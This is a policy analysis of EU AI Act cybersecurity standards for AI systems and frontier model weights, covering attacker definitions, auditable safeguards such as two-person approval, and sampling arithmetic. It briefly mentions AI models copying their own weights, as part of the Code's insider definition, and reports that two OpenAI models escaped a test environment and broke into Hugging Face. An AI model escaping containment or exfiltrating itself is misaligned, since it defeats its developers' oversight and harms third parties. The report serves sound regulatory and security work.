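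The draft standard excludes conventional cybersecurity, so it may not cover attacks like the one with a recruiter's stolen password. If its annex lists the whole paragraph as covered, the Commission should object. If the annex identifies the gap, the Commission can cite the standard with a narrower presumption, and the provider will have to show separately that it protects its passwords.

### The product criterion and model weights

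For frontier models, the product criterion seems to create a problem that the Commission has not publicly addressed, so what follows is an inference. Whether a thief can copy a model's weights depends largely on how the developer runs itself, including which employees can access the file, whether a second person has to approve a copy, and how quickly somebody investigates a strange login. These practices are not properties of the model, so two developers could keep identical models on identical servers and one developer's weights could still be much easier to steal. Yet the criterion discourages drafters from regulating the organisation.

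prEN 18282 already follows this pattern, since it leaves organisational controls mainly to an informative annex. Working Group 5 has not publicly explained why, and the criterion may not be the reason, but the result is what one would expect from it.

Careful wording can solve part of the problem. A requirement that no single account can copy the weights off the server applies to the infrastructure, and a tester can check it by logging in and trying, whereas a requirement to "employ competent security staff" applies to the company. But no wording can make employee vetting or a guard's alertness a technical property.

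The Commission could use the standardisation request to bring more organisational security measures into the standard. Under the 2016 guide, management system requirements are a defect only if the request did not ask for them. EN 18286 covers how a provider manages its work, and the Commission could cite it because Article 17 requires a quality management system. Article 55(1)(d) also places its duty on the provider and extends it to physical infrastructure, so a request for a standard under that article could explicitly ask for requirements on staff access, vetting and incident response. If the Commission reused the approach it took for high-risk systems, the drafters might produce a standard that covered encryption and query limits well but included little about the people with access to the weights.

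### What the courts expect of the Commission

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. The builder laid the floors on crushed rock that contained pyrite, the floors and ceilings cracked, and the repairs cost €1.5 million. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish courts had to apply the national version of a harmonised standard for such rock. They asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private body had written.

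The Court said that it could. A cited standard forms part of EU law because it determines which products benefit from the presumption. Private experts write it, but the law's essential requirements strictly govern it, and the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work. The phrase "detailed monitoring", which the Ombudswoman quoted to the Commission, comes from a passage about the terms of the 1998 mandate for that standard, so it is less clearly a general rule than it may sound. The Commission has nevertheless accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for checking final drafts. Since the ruling, it has also moved citations into the part of the Official Journal reserved for legislation.

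The court did not specify how thorough the technical review must be. An official could probably meet the requirement by comparing prEN 18282 with the checklist, without trying any attacks.

Two other points in the ruling matter for AI. First, member states may not impose additional requirements on products that meet a cited standard, and Germany had already lost a case for doing so with construction products. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, a national authority that thought a cited cybersecurity standard too weak could not simply add its own stricter test for every hiring tool. Second, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the standard did not bind a national court deciding how a breach of contract could be proved. An employer that sued the CV-screening company might therefore be able to rely on attacks that the cybersecurity standard does not mention. But the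 Court based this second holding on the limited purpose of the construction directive, so it may not apply to the AI Act.

### Who may read a cited standard

In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations won access to harmonised standards that the Commission had refused to release. The Court reasoned that people must be able to read the law that applies to them. According to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*, the national standards organisations have since set up platforms where people can read cited standards.

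The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) went further in April 2026, in a case about ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions that an EU directive makes compulsory. It ruled that people affected by the directive must have free access to those methods, at the EU's expense. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it left copyright untouched, so the right to read a standard does not include a right to republish it. ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, IEC, have resisted disclosure of their own texts. In *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they argued that the Commission should have consulted them and separately assessed the public interest in international standards.

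During the enquiry, when comments could still change the cybersecurity standard, a German copy of the draft, prEN 18282, cost about €150. The right to read the standard free of charge begins only when the Commission cites it, after the text is final.

### Objecting to a standard

Only member states and the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection to a cited standard. If the Dutch researcher found that a test in the cited standard missed a common kind of data poisoning, she would have to persuade her government or the Parliament to object.

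She would do better to object before the standard is cited. In the 2016 guide, the European Commission tells its officials to check for any formal objection, or information about a possible one, before they assess the substance. An objection made between publication and citation could delay the citation, but after citation providers keep the presumption while the Commission considers the objection. The guide describes removing or restricting a citation as "much more cumbersome".

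An objector also has to convince the institution that approved the standard. New evidence would make this easier, such as a demonstration that a system can pass every test in the standard and still be compromised by an attack that takes few resources. Such evidence may take a while to appear, because most providers of high-risk systems will assess themselves and have little reason to publish successful attacks.

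## What general-purpose providers have to show until a standard exists

The Commission has not requested a standard for the security duty in Article 55, so most leading developers rely on the Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The Code describes the minimum level of attacker they have to resist and lists 25 safeguards. An auditor could test several of these safeguards as written. Providers decide how far beyond that minimum to go, and their public claims are too vague to compare.

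### The attackers a provider has to name

Independent experts wrote the security rules in Commitment 6 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A provider that signs the code must protect its model and physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable. It starts by setting a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its protection should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the provider expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities.

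The glossary describes the outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for attacks, but no access to the company. A hired team's failure to reach the weights in two weeks, as in the earlier example, would therefore not show that the developer had met even the minimum.

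An auditor could run a more realistic test. A budget of €1 million would cover ten testers for four months at €25,000 per person per month, which is a plausible commercial rate. But criminals may use stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which a law-abiding tester could not, and one team's failure would not prove that the next team would fail. The Code does not specify how many attempts the protection has to withstand.

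The definition of insiders is broad but sets no such limits on skill or resources. It includes disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that copy their own weights to another machine. A provider could therefore claim to resist insiders after planning only for a disgruntled junior researcher, even if its head of infrastructure could steal the weights.

Foreign intelligence services are not named, so they count only if the provider expects them to attack. The developer of one of the world's most capable models could hardly deny expecting this, but the provider makes that judgement first, and the AI Office would have to challenge it if it disagreed.

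Under an exemption in Commitment 6, a provider need not protect a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But the Code specifies no benchmark for the comparison, and a model can be worse than a free one at mathematics and better at biology. The provider decides when a model qualifies, and more of its older models will qualify as free models improve.

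### The safeguards and their substitutes

Appendix 4 of the Code pairs 25 objectives with a safeguard for each. These safeguards, or controls in the usual sense, fall into five groups:

- **General security.** This is the conventional cybersecurity that prEN 18282 excludes: a second login step, separate guest networks, email filtering, rules on USB sticks and regular software updates.
- **Stored weights.** The provider keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy and sets up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. It encrypts the weights, decrypts them only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and restricts and inspects the data centres.
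- **Interfaces.** Only people and programs with explicit authorisation may reach the weights, and the provider rechecks the list at least every six months. It also limits how fast data can leave.
- **Insiders.** The provider checks the background of anyone who might get access, trains staff to report suspicious behaviour, runs models in sealed-off environments and looks for tampering in the training data.
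- **Assurance.** The provider hires testers to attack its systems, pays outsiders who report flaws, tests the integrity of its staff and keeps a security team to respond to alarms.

The European Commission lets providers replace any of these safeguards with another that achieves the same objective. For example, a developer might store its encryption keys in a central security device instead of the Trusted Platform Module that the appendix specifies, which is a chip built into each computer. The central device may well be safer in a large data centre, so it would be a mistake to forbid it. However, an auditor then has to judge whether the device is as good as the chip, instead of just checking for the chip. The stated objective, "prevention of unauthorised access", is not much help in deciding this, because no safeguard prevents all unauthorised access.

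Providers may also introduce the safeguards in stages as their models become more capable. They then do not have to protect an early, weak version as strongly as a finished frontier model, but they must also decide when to add each safeguard.

### Which provisions an auditor could test

| Subject | What an auditor could check now | What needs a further criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Security Goal | Whether it covers outsiders and insiders | Which insiders and states it must cover, and how often an attack may succeed |
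| Copies of the weights | Whether every copy found is in the register, and whether copying a dummy file to an unmanaged laptop sets off an alert | How thoroughly to search for unregistered copies |
| Encryption | Whether it gives at least 256-bit security | When the weights also need protection inside the processor, which the provider adds "as appropriate" |
| Access | Whether each person has authorisation, uses a second login step and was rechecked within six months | How many people with access are too many |
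| Interfaces | Whether a limit on outgoing data exists and works | How low the limit must be |
| Staff | Whether everyone with possible access had a background check | How deep the check must go |
| Simulated attacks | Whether they took place | How often is "frequent", and what result counts as failure |

A developer could report that it limits outgoing data without stating the limit, but the protection depends on that number. If an interface lets out one megabyte a second, an intruder can take a one-terabyte file of weights in less than twelve days. At one kilobyte a second, the same theft takes almost 32 years.

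The drafters left out such numbers deliberately. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) states that it contains no key performance indicators, that readers should not expect any in the final version, and that the chairs sharpened the reporting commitments instead. So the AI Office has to read each provider's explanation and decide whether it is good enough. That may work for a handful of companies, but another official could read the same file and decide differently.

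The appendix calls for regular independent security reviews to validate the safeguards "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large developer with a good security team can conclude that its expertise is adequate and never commission an outside review. Simulated attacks have no such condition, but the developer's own staff may carry them out.

### What the AI Office receives

A provider explains its security in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to state the Security Goal, describe all the safeguards and explain how they meet the goal. If the provider has substituted a safeguard, it has to justify the substitute. It also has to explain how far its protection matches international standards or other guidance. The European Commission's example of such guidance is a report on model weights by RAND, an American research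 institute. The provider also has to include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

The provider may not black out passages unless national security law requires it. A provider acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to fifteen business days late. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable but need not describe the safeguards, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learned how its developer protects the weights. For its most capable models, a provider normally updates the report every six months.

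The public gets much less information. Providers publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercial secrets and, with good reason, details that would help an attacker. But the CV-screening company that licenses the model will normally see only the summary.

Providers must also report incidents. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, the provider must send a first report within five days of learning of the involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. His complaint suggests that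 the reporting system had not given the EU early warning, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the five-day rule, because the deadline may not have passed when the post appeared.

According to the same article, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office, including about the model's cybersecurity. The CV-screening company could do this, but it would first need some reason to believe that the developer had protected the model poorly.

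### Who has signed and what they claim

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the signatories probably do not have a model with systemic risk, so the chapter's extra duties would not apply to them. The chapter's chairs, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

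Meta declined to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed it by January 2026, according to the article of that name on Kris Yotam's wiki. If these companies offer models with systemic risk in the EU, they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

Signatories differ in what they tell the public about attackers. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its public summary under the Code, and the document largely follows the headings of Appendix 4. OpenAI says it encrypts the weights, screens its staff, limits how fast data can leave and requires several people to approve access, a measure that is not on the Code's list. OpenAI also cites certification under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months.

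OpenAI does not name an attacker that it can resist in the summary. It holds ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 certificates, but neither sets a level of attacker that a company must withstand. The Security Goal may be in the confidential Model Report, and the Code does not require OpenAI to publish it. But a customer cannot tell from the public text whether OpenAI is preparing for a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

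Anthropic has published more about attackers, though its wording has become harder to test. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic would check whether its models were "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. When it signed the Code that summer, it said it had recently clarified which attackers its standard covered. In its 2026 Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes and expects to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

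In the 2026 claim, "most attackers" could mean everyone except a few intelligence services, which would make it stronger than the 2025 claim. It could also mean most people who attempt an attack, which would make it much weaker, because most of them are amateurs. An auditor could test the 2025 claim by hiring a team that resembled a capable criminal group, but would need a list of attackers before testing the 2026 claim.

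Anthropic's caution about the future is fair, because nobody can promise to stop an attack that does not exist yet. The company has also published dated goals that outsiders can check. It wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, and in October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to that list. It has built prototypes of its main systems under extreme security, but earlier in the year it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. It has redacted parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers.

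The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, compared five companies' policies with the Code's security measures in a 2025 table, *Indicator Risk Treatment*. Such comparisons are useful, but they cover only what companies have written.

### Texts that a standard could draw on

ETSI already has a European standard on AI security, EN 304 223, which sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems. The Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal, so following it gives providers no presumption of conformity.

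EN 304 223 began as a British project. In 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed writing a voluntary code and using it as the basis for a global standard. The department's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by the security architect John Sotiropoulos, names the ETSI specification that the code would contribute to. ETSI later turned that specification into EN 304 223.

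The UK Government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires developers to ensure that an AI system has only the permissions it needs on other systems. An auditor could apply this to the CV-screening tool by listing its permissions and asking the company to justify each one. The code also requires a company that hires an outside provider to carry out due diligence on it, but only recommends ensuring that the provider follows the code, so read literally, it allows the company to ignore the findings.

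The British text sets out controls, some of them testable, and requires organisations to evaluate the threats they face, but it does not set a minimum level of attacker that they must defend against. Unless ETSI changed this when it adapted the text, a frontier developer could meet EN 304 223 and still have protected its model weights only against amateurs.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers' operations that each would probably stop.

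| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber units | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

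The report defines an attacker for each level and recommends safeguards to match. But it is research, not a standard, and its safeguards are a first attempt at what each level requires. Nobody has shown that a company with all the level 3 safeguards would stop ten professionals with a million dollars. The researchers also judged that protection at level 5 was not yet possible and would need help from governments.

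The Code describes its outside attacker almost exactly as RAND does at security level 3 (SL3), with euros in place of dollars. An earlier version of the Code apparently required the level as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based an example company framework on the third draft, and that framework required security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". After the final Code appeared, METR (2025) replaced this with a requirement to protect against "threat actors". The final Code therefore kept RAND's attacker but seems to have dropped the level, so a provider now has to aim at stopping the ten professionals without any reference to what RAND thinks that would take.

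The Code is still the best starting point of the three for a standard under Article 55. It covers organisational safeguards such as background checks, which prEN 18282 mostly leaves to an informative annex, and it both sets out controls and partly defines the attacker. Like the other two texts, it lacks a test that connects the controls to the attacker.

### What the 2026 Action Plan adds

In July 2026, the European Commission published plans for more outside testing in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. According to the plan, most of the leading organisations that evaluate AI models before release are outside the EU. The Commission promises criteria for outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, and an EU capacity to evaluate AI models in 2027. Those evaluations must cover cybersecurity. The plan has no legal force, as The Record reported in *EU unveils cyber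 plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

The new capacity can examine a model and the measures its provider has taken against systemic risks, and the AI Office can use the results. But it will not be a conformity assessment body and cannot certify that a provider complies with Article 55, and a good result would not create a presumption of conformity.

Cybersecurity in this plan mostly means the harm a model could do to others. An evaluator might find that a model can break into a simulated power station without human help, but that would not show whether a thief could break into the developer's network and take the model. The Code covers the two separately, with outside evaluators of models in Appendix 3 and outside reviews of security in Appendix 4. The Commission refers to Appendix 3 when it explains the role of the new capacity.

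The criteria for evaluators could therefore leave out the people who would test the protection of the weights. An expert in measuring a model's hacking skills may never have tested a data centre's security. The Commission could easily avoid this gap by including security testing in the call for the new capacity and setting criteria for security testers as well. The capacity is also supposed to assess whether providers' "mitigation measures" work, and the Code counts security among the measures against systemic risk.

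The two subjects are nevertheless connected, because a provider has to set its Security Goal in light of what its models can do. An evaluation showing a large jump in hacking ability should therefore lead to stronger protection for the weights. The Commission cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models complete alone doubled within months.

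The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026), an American policy group, warns that developers could face several inconsistent evaluation processes if the EU's plans diverge from those of its partners. Common criteria would reduce this problem only if evaluators in London or Washington also accepted them.

### Whether to request a standard now

The first argument for a request is legal certainty. Bertuzzi warns that companies could wait until at least 2030 for it, which assumes that the Code does not provide it. The European Commission partly disagrees and argues that signatories get more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Both can be right. A signatory knows which questions the AI Office will ask, but not which answers it will accept, because "appropriate" and "frequent" have no agreed meaning. A presumption of conformity would mainly help the provider, though,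 and the public would gain only if the standard contained a real test.

A better reason for a standard is that it would make companies' claims comparable. OpenAI lists its safeguards without saying which attackers they are meant to stop, and Anthropic refers to "most attackers", so a customer cannot tell which company protects its model better. If a standard defined attackers and tests, both companies could state the level of protection they had reached, and an auditor could check it.

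Anthropic has itself made an argument for common rules. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company rewrote its policy in February 2026 because it now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since it would otherwise fall behind. RAND's level 4 is an example. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*) notes that the company recommends this level to the whole industry, along with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

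If a developer isolates its network and this slows its researchers, a rival that takes the risk gets ahead. A common standard would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it, because harmonised standards are voluntary and do not reach developers that stay out of the EU market. Anthropic has not asked for a harmonised standard, so its argument supports common requirements in general more than harmonised standards in particular.

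According to Bertuzzi, the Commission wants to test the Code first. A standard might not appear before spring 2029, which is one objection to pursuing it but also a reason to start early. Providers can use the Code until the standard exists, so they would lose nothing while the committee worked. A faster route is possible. The British project went from a public consultation in May 2024 to a European standard by early 2026, partly because it left each organisation to make the hardest choice, which attacker to defend against.

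The speed of change is a more serious objection. When it signed the Code, Anthropic argued that the best policies are flexible, because AI "moves fast and changes constantly". It wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to play a central part in setting common practices. A standard that prescribed particular products or settings could be out of date before the Commission cited it.

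Defining an attacker by resources keeps a standard current for longer than listing safeguards does. Ten professionals with €1 million and the AI tools of 2029 will be able to do far more than the same ten could in 2024, so protection that stopped them in 2024 may no longer be enough. The test could become harder without a change to the standard's wording, provided testers used current tools. The safeguards would still need regular revision. The Future of Life Institute page includes the chairs' proposal to review the Code about every two years and allow emergency updates in rare cases. A European standard would have to go through its drafting procedure again to be revised.

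Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about industry influence in JTC 21 applies even more strongly here. If only 5 to 15 companies have the duty, their engineers hold most of the practical knowledge about protecting frontier models, and they would help to write the standard that their employers have to meet. Independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from providers, so moving the work to a standards committee could give companies more control over the text.

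Leaving common practices to the Frontier Model Forum would not solve this, since its members are the developers. The Commission could instead make the most important choices in its request, by specifying which attackers the standard has to cover and requiring a test with a stated result. Engineers would then work out how to run the test. The committee could still write a weak test, but it could not quietly substitute a less capable attacker, such as an amateur instead of a state intelligence service.

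Because there are few providers, another solution is for the AI Office to read every Model Report, compare the safeguards and issue guidance on what it considers adequate, which it could do within months. The chairs wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, or several for each provider. Guidance would not create a presumption of conformity, and customers would still not see the reports, but it could supply the missing numbers sooner than any committee could.

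The AI Office can both issue its own guidance and request a standard, because experience with the guidance would show the standard's drafters which numbers work. That favours requesting a narrow standard soon, limited to protecting models and their infrastructure and starting from the Code's figure of ten professionals. A standard covering all of Article 55 would take longer and would have to settle questions about model evaluation on which there is much less agreement.

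## Writing a security requirement that an auditor can test

Drafters of a standard under Article 55 would have to turn "protect the weights from ten professionals" into text that two auditors would apply in the same way. A rule that a second person must approve every access to unreleased model weights shows the difficulty. It would stop a thief who hijacks one employee's account from getting the weights. The Code does not require this, and its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets each authorised person act alone.

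Anthropic's May 2025 report on new security measures describes how the company controls access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. OpenAI also says that several people have to approve access. A customer cannot tell from either description how well the safeguard works.

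### The parts of a testable requirement

NIST, the US standards agency, has written testable requirements for companies that handle sensitive government information. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) breaks each requirement into statements that an assessor can find true or false. For privileged accounts, which have administrator powers, the assessor determines whether the company has defined who may hold one, whether only those people do, and whether they have to use an ordinary account for ordinary work.

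The assessor can examine records such as a system-generated list of accounts, interview administrators, and test whether the mechanism works as it should. Each finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". A finding is also "other than satisfied" when the assessor could not get enough information, so a company cannot avoid that result by withholding its logs.

This method has two weak points. The first statement contains a blank that the company fills in, and a company that writes "all engineers" can give 800 people administrator powers and still pass. The assessor also chooses which methods to use and how many records to check, so reading the policy might be enough. Ross and Pillitteri let the customer decide how deep and how broad the assessment should be. That works if the customer is a government agency whose own information is at risk, but a frontier developer that hired its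 own assessor would be deciding how thoroughly it is examined.

NIST's general catalogue of controls leaves a similar blank in its rule on two-person approval, where the organisation lists the actions that need it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft meant to defend against the most capable state attackers, keeps that wording and adds guidance. The list should emphasise operations on the most capable models and their encryption keys, and at least one approver for weight operations must come from the most thoroughly vetted staff. But the organisation still writes the list, so a developer might include copying the weights to another data centre and forget a debugging tool that can read them.

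### One safeguard written three ways

The drafters could write the safeguard as a goal:

> The provider shall ensure that no single person can gain access to unreleased model weights.

An auditor can fail the provider after finding one employee who can copy the weights alone, but finding nobody doesn't prove that the provider meets the goal, because a more thorough auditor might have found someone. A provider could satisfy an auditor with a convincing account of how approval works for its main storage, while its nightly backups sit on a server that any administrator can read. The goal's one advantage is that the backup server breaches it even if the drafters never thought about backups.

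They could instead require a documented process:

> The provider shall document a procedure under which two authorised people approve access to unreleased model weights, shall train its staff in the procedure and shall review it every year.

Two auditors would almost certainly agree on whether a provider meets this requirement. They would find the procedure, the training records and the date of the last review. This evidence would show that the provider has a sensible policy and has told its staff about it, but not that anyone follows it. The provider would pass even if approvers accepted every request within seconds, or if engineers in a hurry used an emergency account that skips approval.

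A measurable requirement takes more space. The figures here are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every copy of unreleased weights, including backups and compressed versions, and every route by which someone can read any part of one, including debugging tools, emergency accounts and a cloud supplier's staff |
| Rule | A second authorised person approves each access in advance, for a stated purpose and for at most eight hours. Programs may read the weights only if two people have approved their current code |
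| Threshold | The audit shows, with 95% confidence, that less than 1% of the past year's accesses broke the rule, and no single account can get around it |
| Evidence | The storage system's own log of every access, matched against the approval records |
| Test | The auditor compares the complete logs by computer, examines 299 randomly selected accesses by hand, and tries every route to a dummy file with one authorised account |

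Programs need a separate rule because thousands of computers may load the weights whenever a model runs, and nobody could approve each load by hand. RAND recommends that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code. It warns that nobody must be able to bypass this approval, whether with a "force submit" button, by opening the files directly or through a software flaw. The scope covers "any part" of the weights because, as RAND points out, someone can rerun a program that reads a single weight until it has read them all. The storage log matters because approval records don't show access that nobody requested.

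An auditor could now conclude that people on the known routes almost always followed the rule during the year, and that the tester could not get around it with one account. This conclusion is much stronger, but the provider could still be insecure. Two engineers might routinely approve each other's requests without reading them. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. The provider might also have authorised 500 people, so a thief would need access to any two of those accounts.

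Capping the number of people with access would help with the second problem. RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 access the weights directly on an isolated network and 20 make copies. Its experts disagreed strongly about such numbers. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to roughly the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

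The measurable version would also be harder for honest companies to pass. In 2025, Anthropic said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. A provider with a bypass in its approval system could pass the process version by documenting the bypass, but would fail the measurable version until it had closed it.

### Design, operation and resistance to attack

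Auditors can check whether a safeguard would work if everyone used it as intended, whether it did work over a period, and whether it holds when someone tries to defeat it. A safeguard can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, according to one expert whom RAND consulted, unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year on classified networks with no internet connection. A review of the design would have missed these events, but automated tests of the running network can reveal them. An attacker might also provoke one, for instance by disrupting a vital service so that staff hurriedly connect a debugging device to the isolated network.

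The certificates and reports that companies cite differ in which of these checks they involve.

| Document | Design | Operation over a period | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Yes, for the management system and the controls the company selects | Partly, through repeat audits | No set level |
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | Yes, on one date | No | No set level |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Yes | Yes, for the controls the company describes | No set level |
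| Common Criteria certificate | Yes, for one version of a product | No | Yes, at a level that depends on the evaluation |

For an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an outside body checks that the company assesses its security risks, chooses controls and keeps the process running. The company defines the scope, so its certificate might cover the service that customers use but leave out the research computers that hold unreleased weights.

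A SOC 2 Type 2 report comes closer to the measurable version of the two-person rule. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to testimony on the US Labor Department's website, the auditor gives an opinion on whether controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period. The report also describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to the Journal of Accountancy. But the opinion covers the controls in management's description of the system, so if management does not list two-person approval, the auditor has no reason to test it. Management may also leave out the controls of a supplier, such as the cloud company whose data centres store the weights.

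The auditor's full report goes only to readers who know the system well enough to understand it. These readers can include regulators, so the AI Office could ask for the report and see how many access records the auditor tested. The public usually learns only that the report exists.

Common Criteria evaluators look for weaknesses in a product and try to exploit them, assuming an attacker of a stated strength. Their report provides the most information about resistance to attack of any of these documents, but it covers only one version and configuration of the product, not the practices of the company using it. For example, a certified chip may protect its encryption keys well in a company where two engineers approve each other's requests.

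Anthropic held both an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report in 2025, but it evidently did not think they were enough, because its security standard also called for an audit of sampled controls and independent attacks by expert testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes "AI Assurance Levels" for outside audits of leading developers. Such labels could make it harder to present a document review as a security test.

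### How many records an auditor has to check

Suppose people accessed the weights 2,000 times last year and a share p of those accesses broke the two-person rule. If the auditor picks n records at random, the probability that all of them pass is (1−p)ⁿ.

| Share that broke the rule | Records checked | Probability that all pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 28% |
| 5% | 59 | Just under 5% |
| 1% | 25 | 78% |
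| 1% | 299 | Just under 5% |

An auditor who checks 25 access records and finds no violations has learned little. If 5% of accesses broke the rule, a sample of that size would still be clean more than a quarter of the time. To rule out a violation rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 59 clean records, and to rule out 1% or more, 299.

The formula assumes that the log is complete, that the auditor picks records at random and that the auditor recognises every breach. If the provider chooses the sample, the formula's result is not valid. An auditor who samples only March will miss a weekend in August when the approval server failed and everyone worked around it. The formula also assumes a very large log, so it slightly overstates the sample needed for a smaller one. If 20 of 2,000 records broke the rule, a sample of about 280 would be enough.

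A computer can check all 2,000 records for a missing approval or an expired permission, so an auditor does not need to sample for those. Sampling matters for questions that need a person's judgement, such as whether the stated purpose was genuine or whether the approver had any basis for agreeing.

Even a large sample of access records is unlikely to reveal a single theft. If one of the 2,000 accesses was a theft, a random sample of 299 records would include it only 15% of the time. Even then, the auditor might not recognise it, because a careful thief gives a plausible reason and gets a colleague's approval. If the thief copied a forgotten backup that keeps no log, no sample would include the theft. A provider whose model had been stolen could therefore still correctly report that at least 99.9% of recorded accesses followed the rule.

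RAND likewise points out that if a less secure copy of the weights exists, an attacker can take that one, however well the others are protected. Sampling measures how reliably staff follow a rule on the routes to the weights that the provider knows about. To find the other routes, someone has to look for them as an attacker would.

### What failed attacks prove

Similar arithmetic applies to attack tests. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1−q)ⁿ. If five teams try to steal a dummy model and all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 45% at 95% confidence, because at that rate all five would fail about 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but the five tests alone cannot show that.

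Ten failures would lower the limit to 26%. Lowering it below 5% would take 59 failures, and the tests would cost €59 million if each team had the €1 million budget of the Code's outside attacker.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that the system stays the same, and that the testers are as capable as real attackers. None of this is quite true. Teams with the same training and tools tend to have the same blind spots, so five failed attempts may be little more evidence than one. Developers also repair weaknesses between tests, which probably makes the system safer but means that the earlier results describe the unrepaired version.

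Testers can get more for the money by starting partway through an attack. RAND recommends giving an elite outside team the system's design, its code and an employee's login details. For the two-person rule, the auditor could give testers one authorised account and ask them to reach the dummy file. If each such attempt cost €50,000, 59 of them would cost just under €3 million. However, they would not show how hard it is to hijack the account.

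RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others have failed. It calls for two such layers against criminal groups and insiders, four against most state operations and eight against the highest-priority ones. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, the whole system fails the review, even if another layer would have stopped a real thief. This rule gives the auditor a clear criterion for failure. After an ordinary test, the provider could argue that an attack that got through one layer was harmless because the next one stopped it.

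A provider could still mislead the auditor by choosing which test results to submit. Suppose 45% of attacks on its system succeed. If it commissions three tests, there is a 91% chance that at least one fails to break in, and the provider can submit that report and withhold the others. A standard would have to require the provider to register each test before it starts and disclose every result. After a successful attack, the provider should fix the vulnerability, and a different team should test the fix.

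### Prescribing the safeguard or the result

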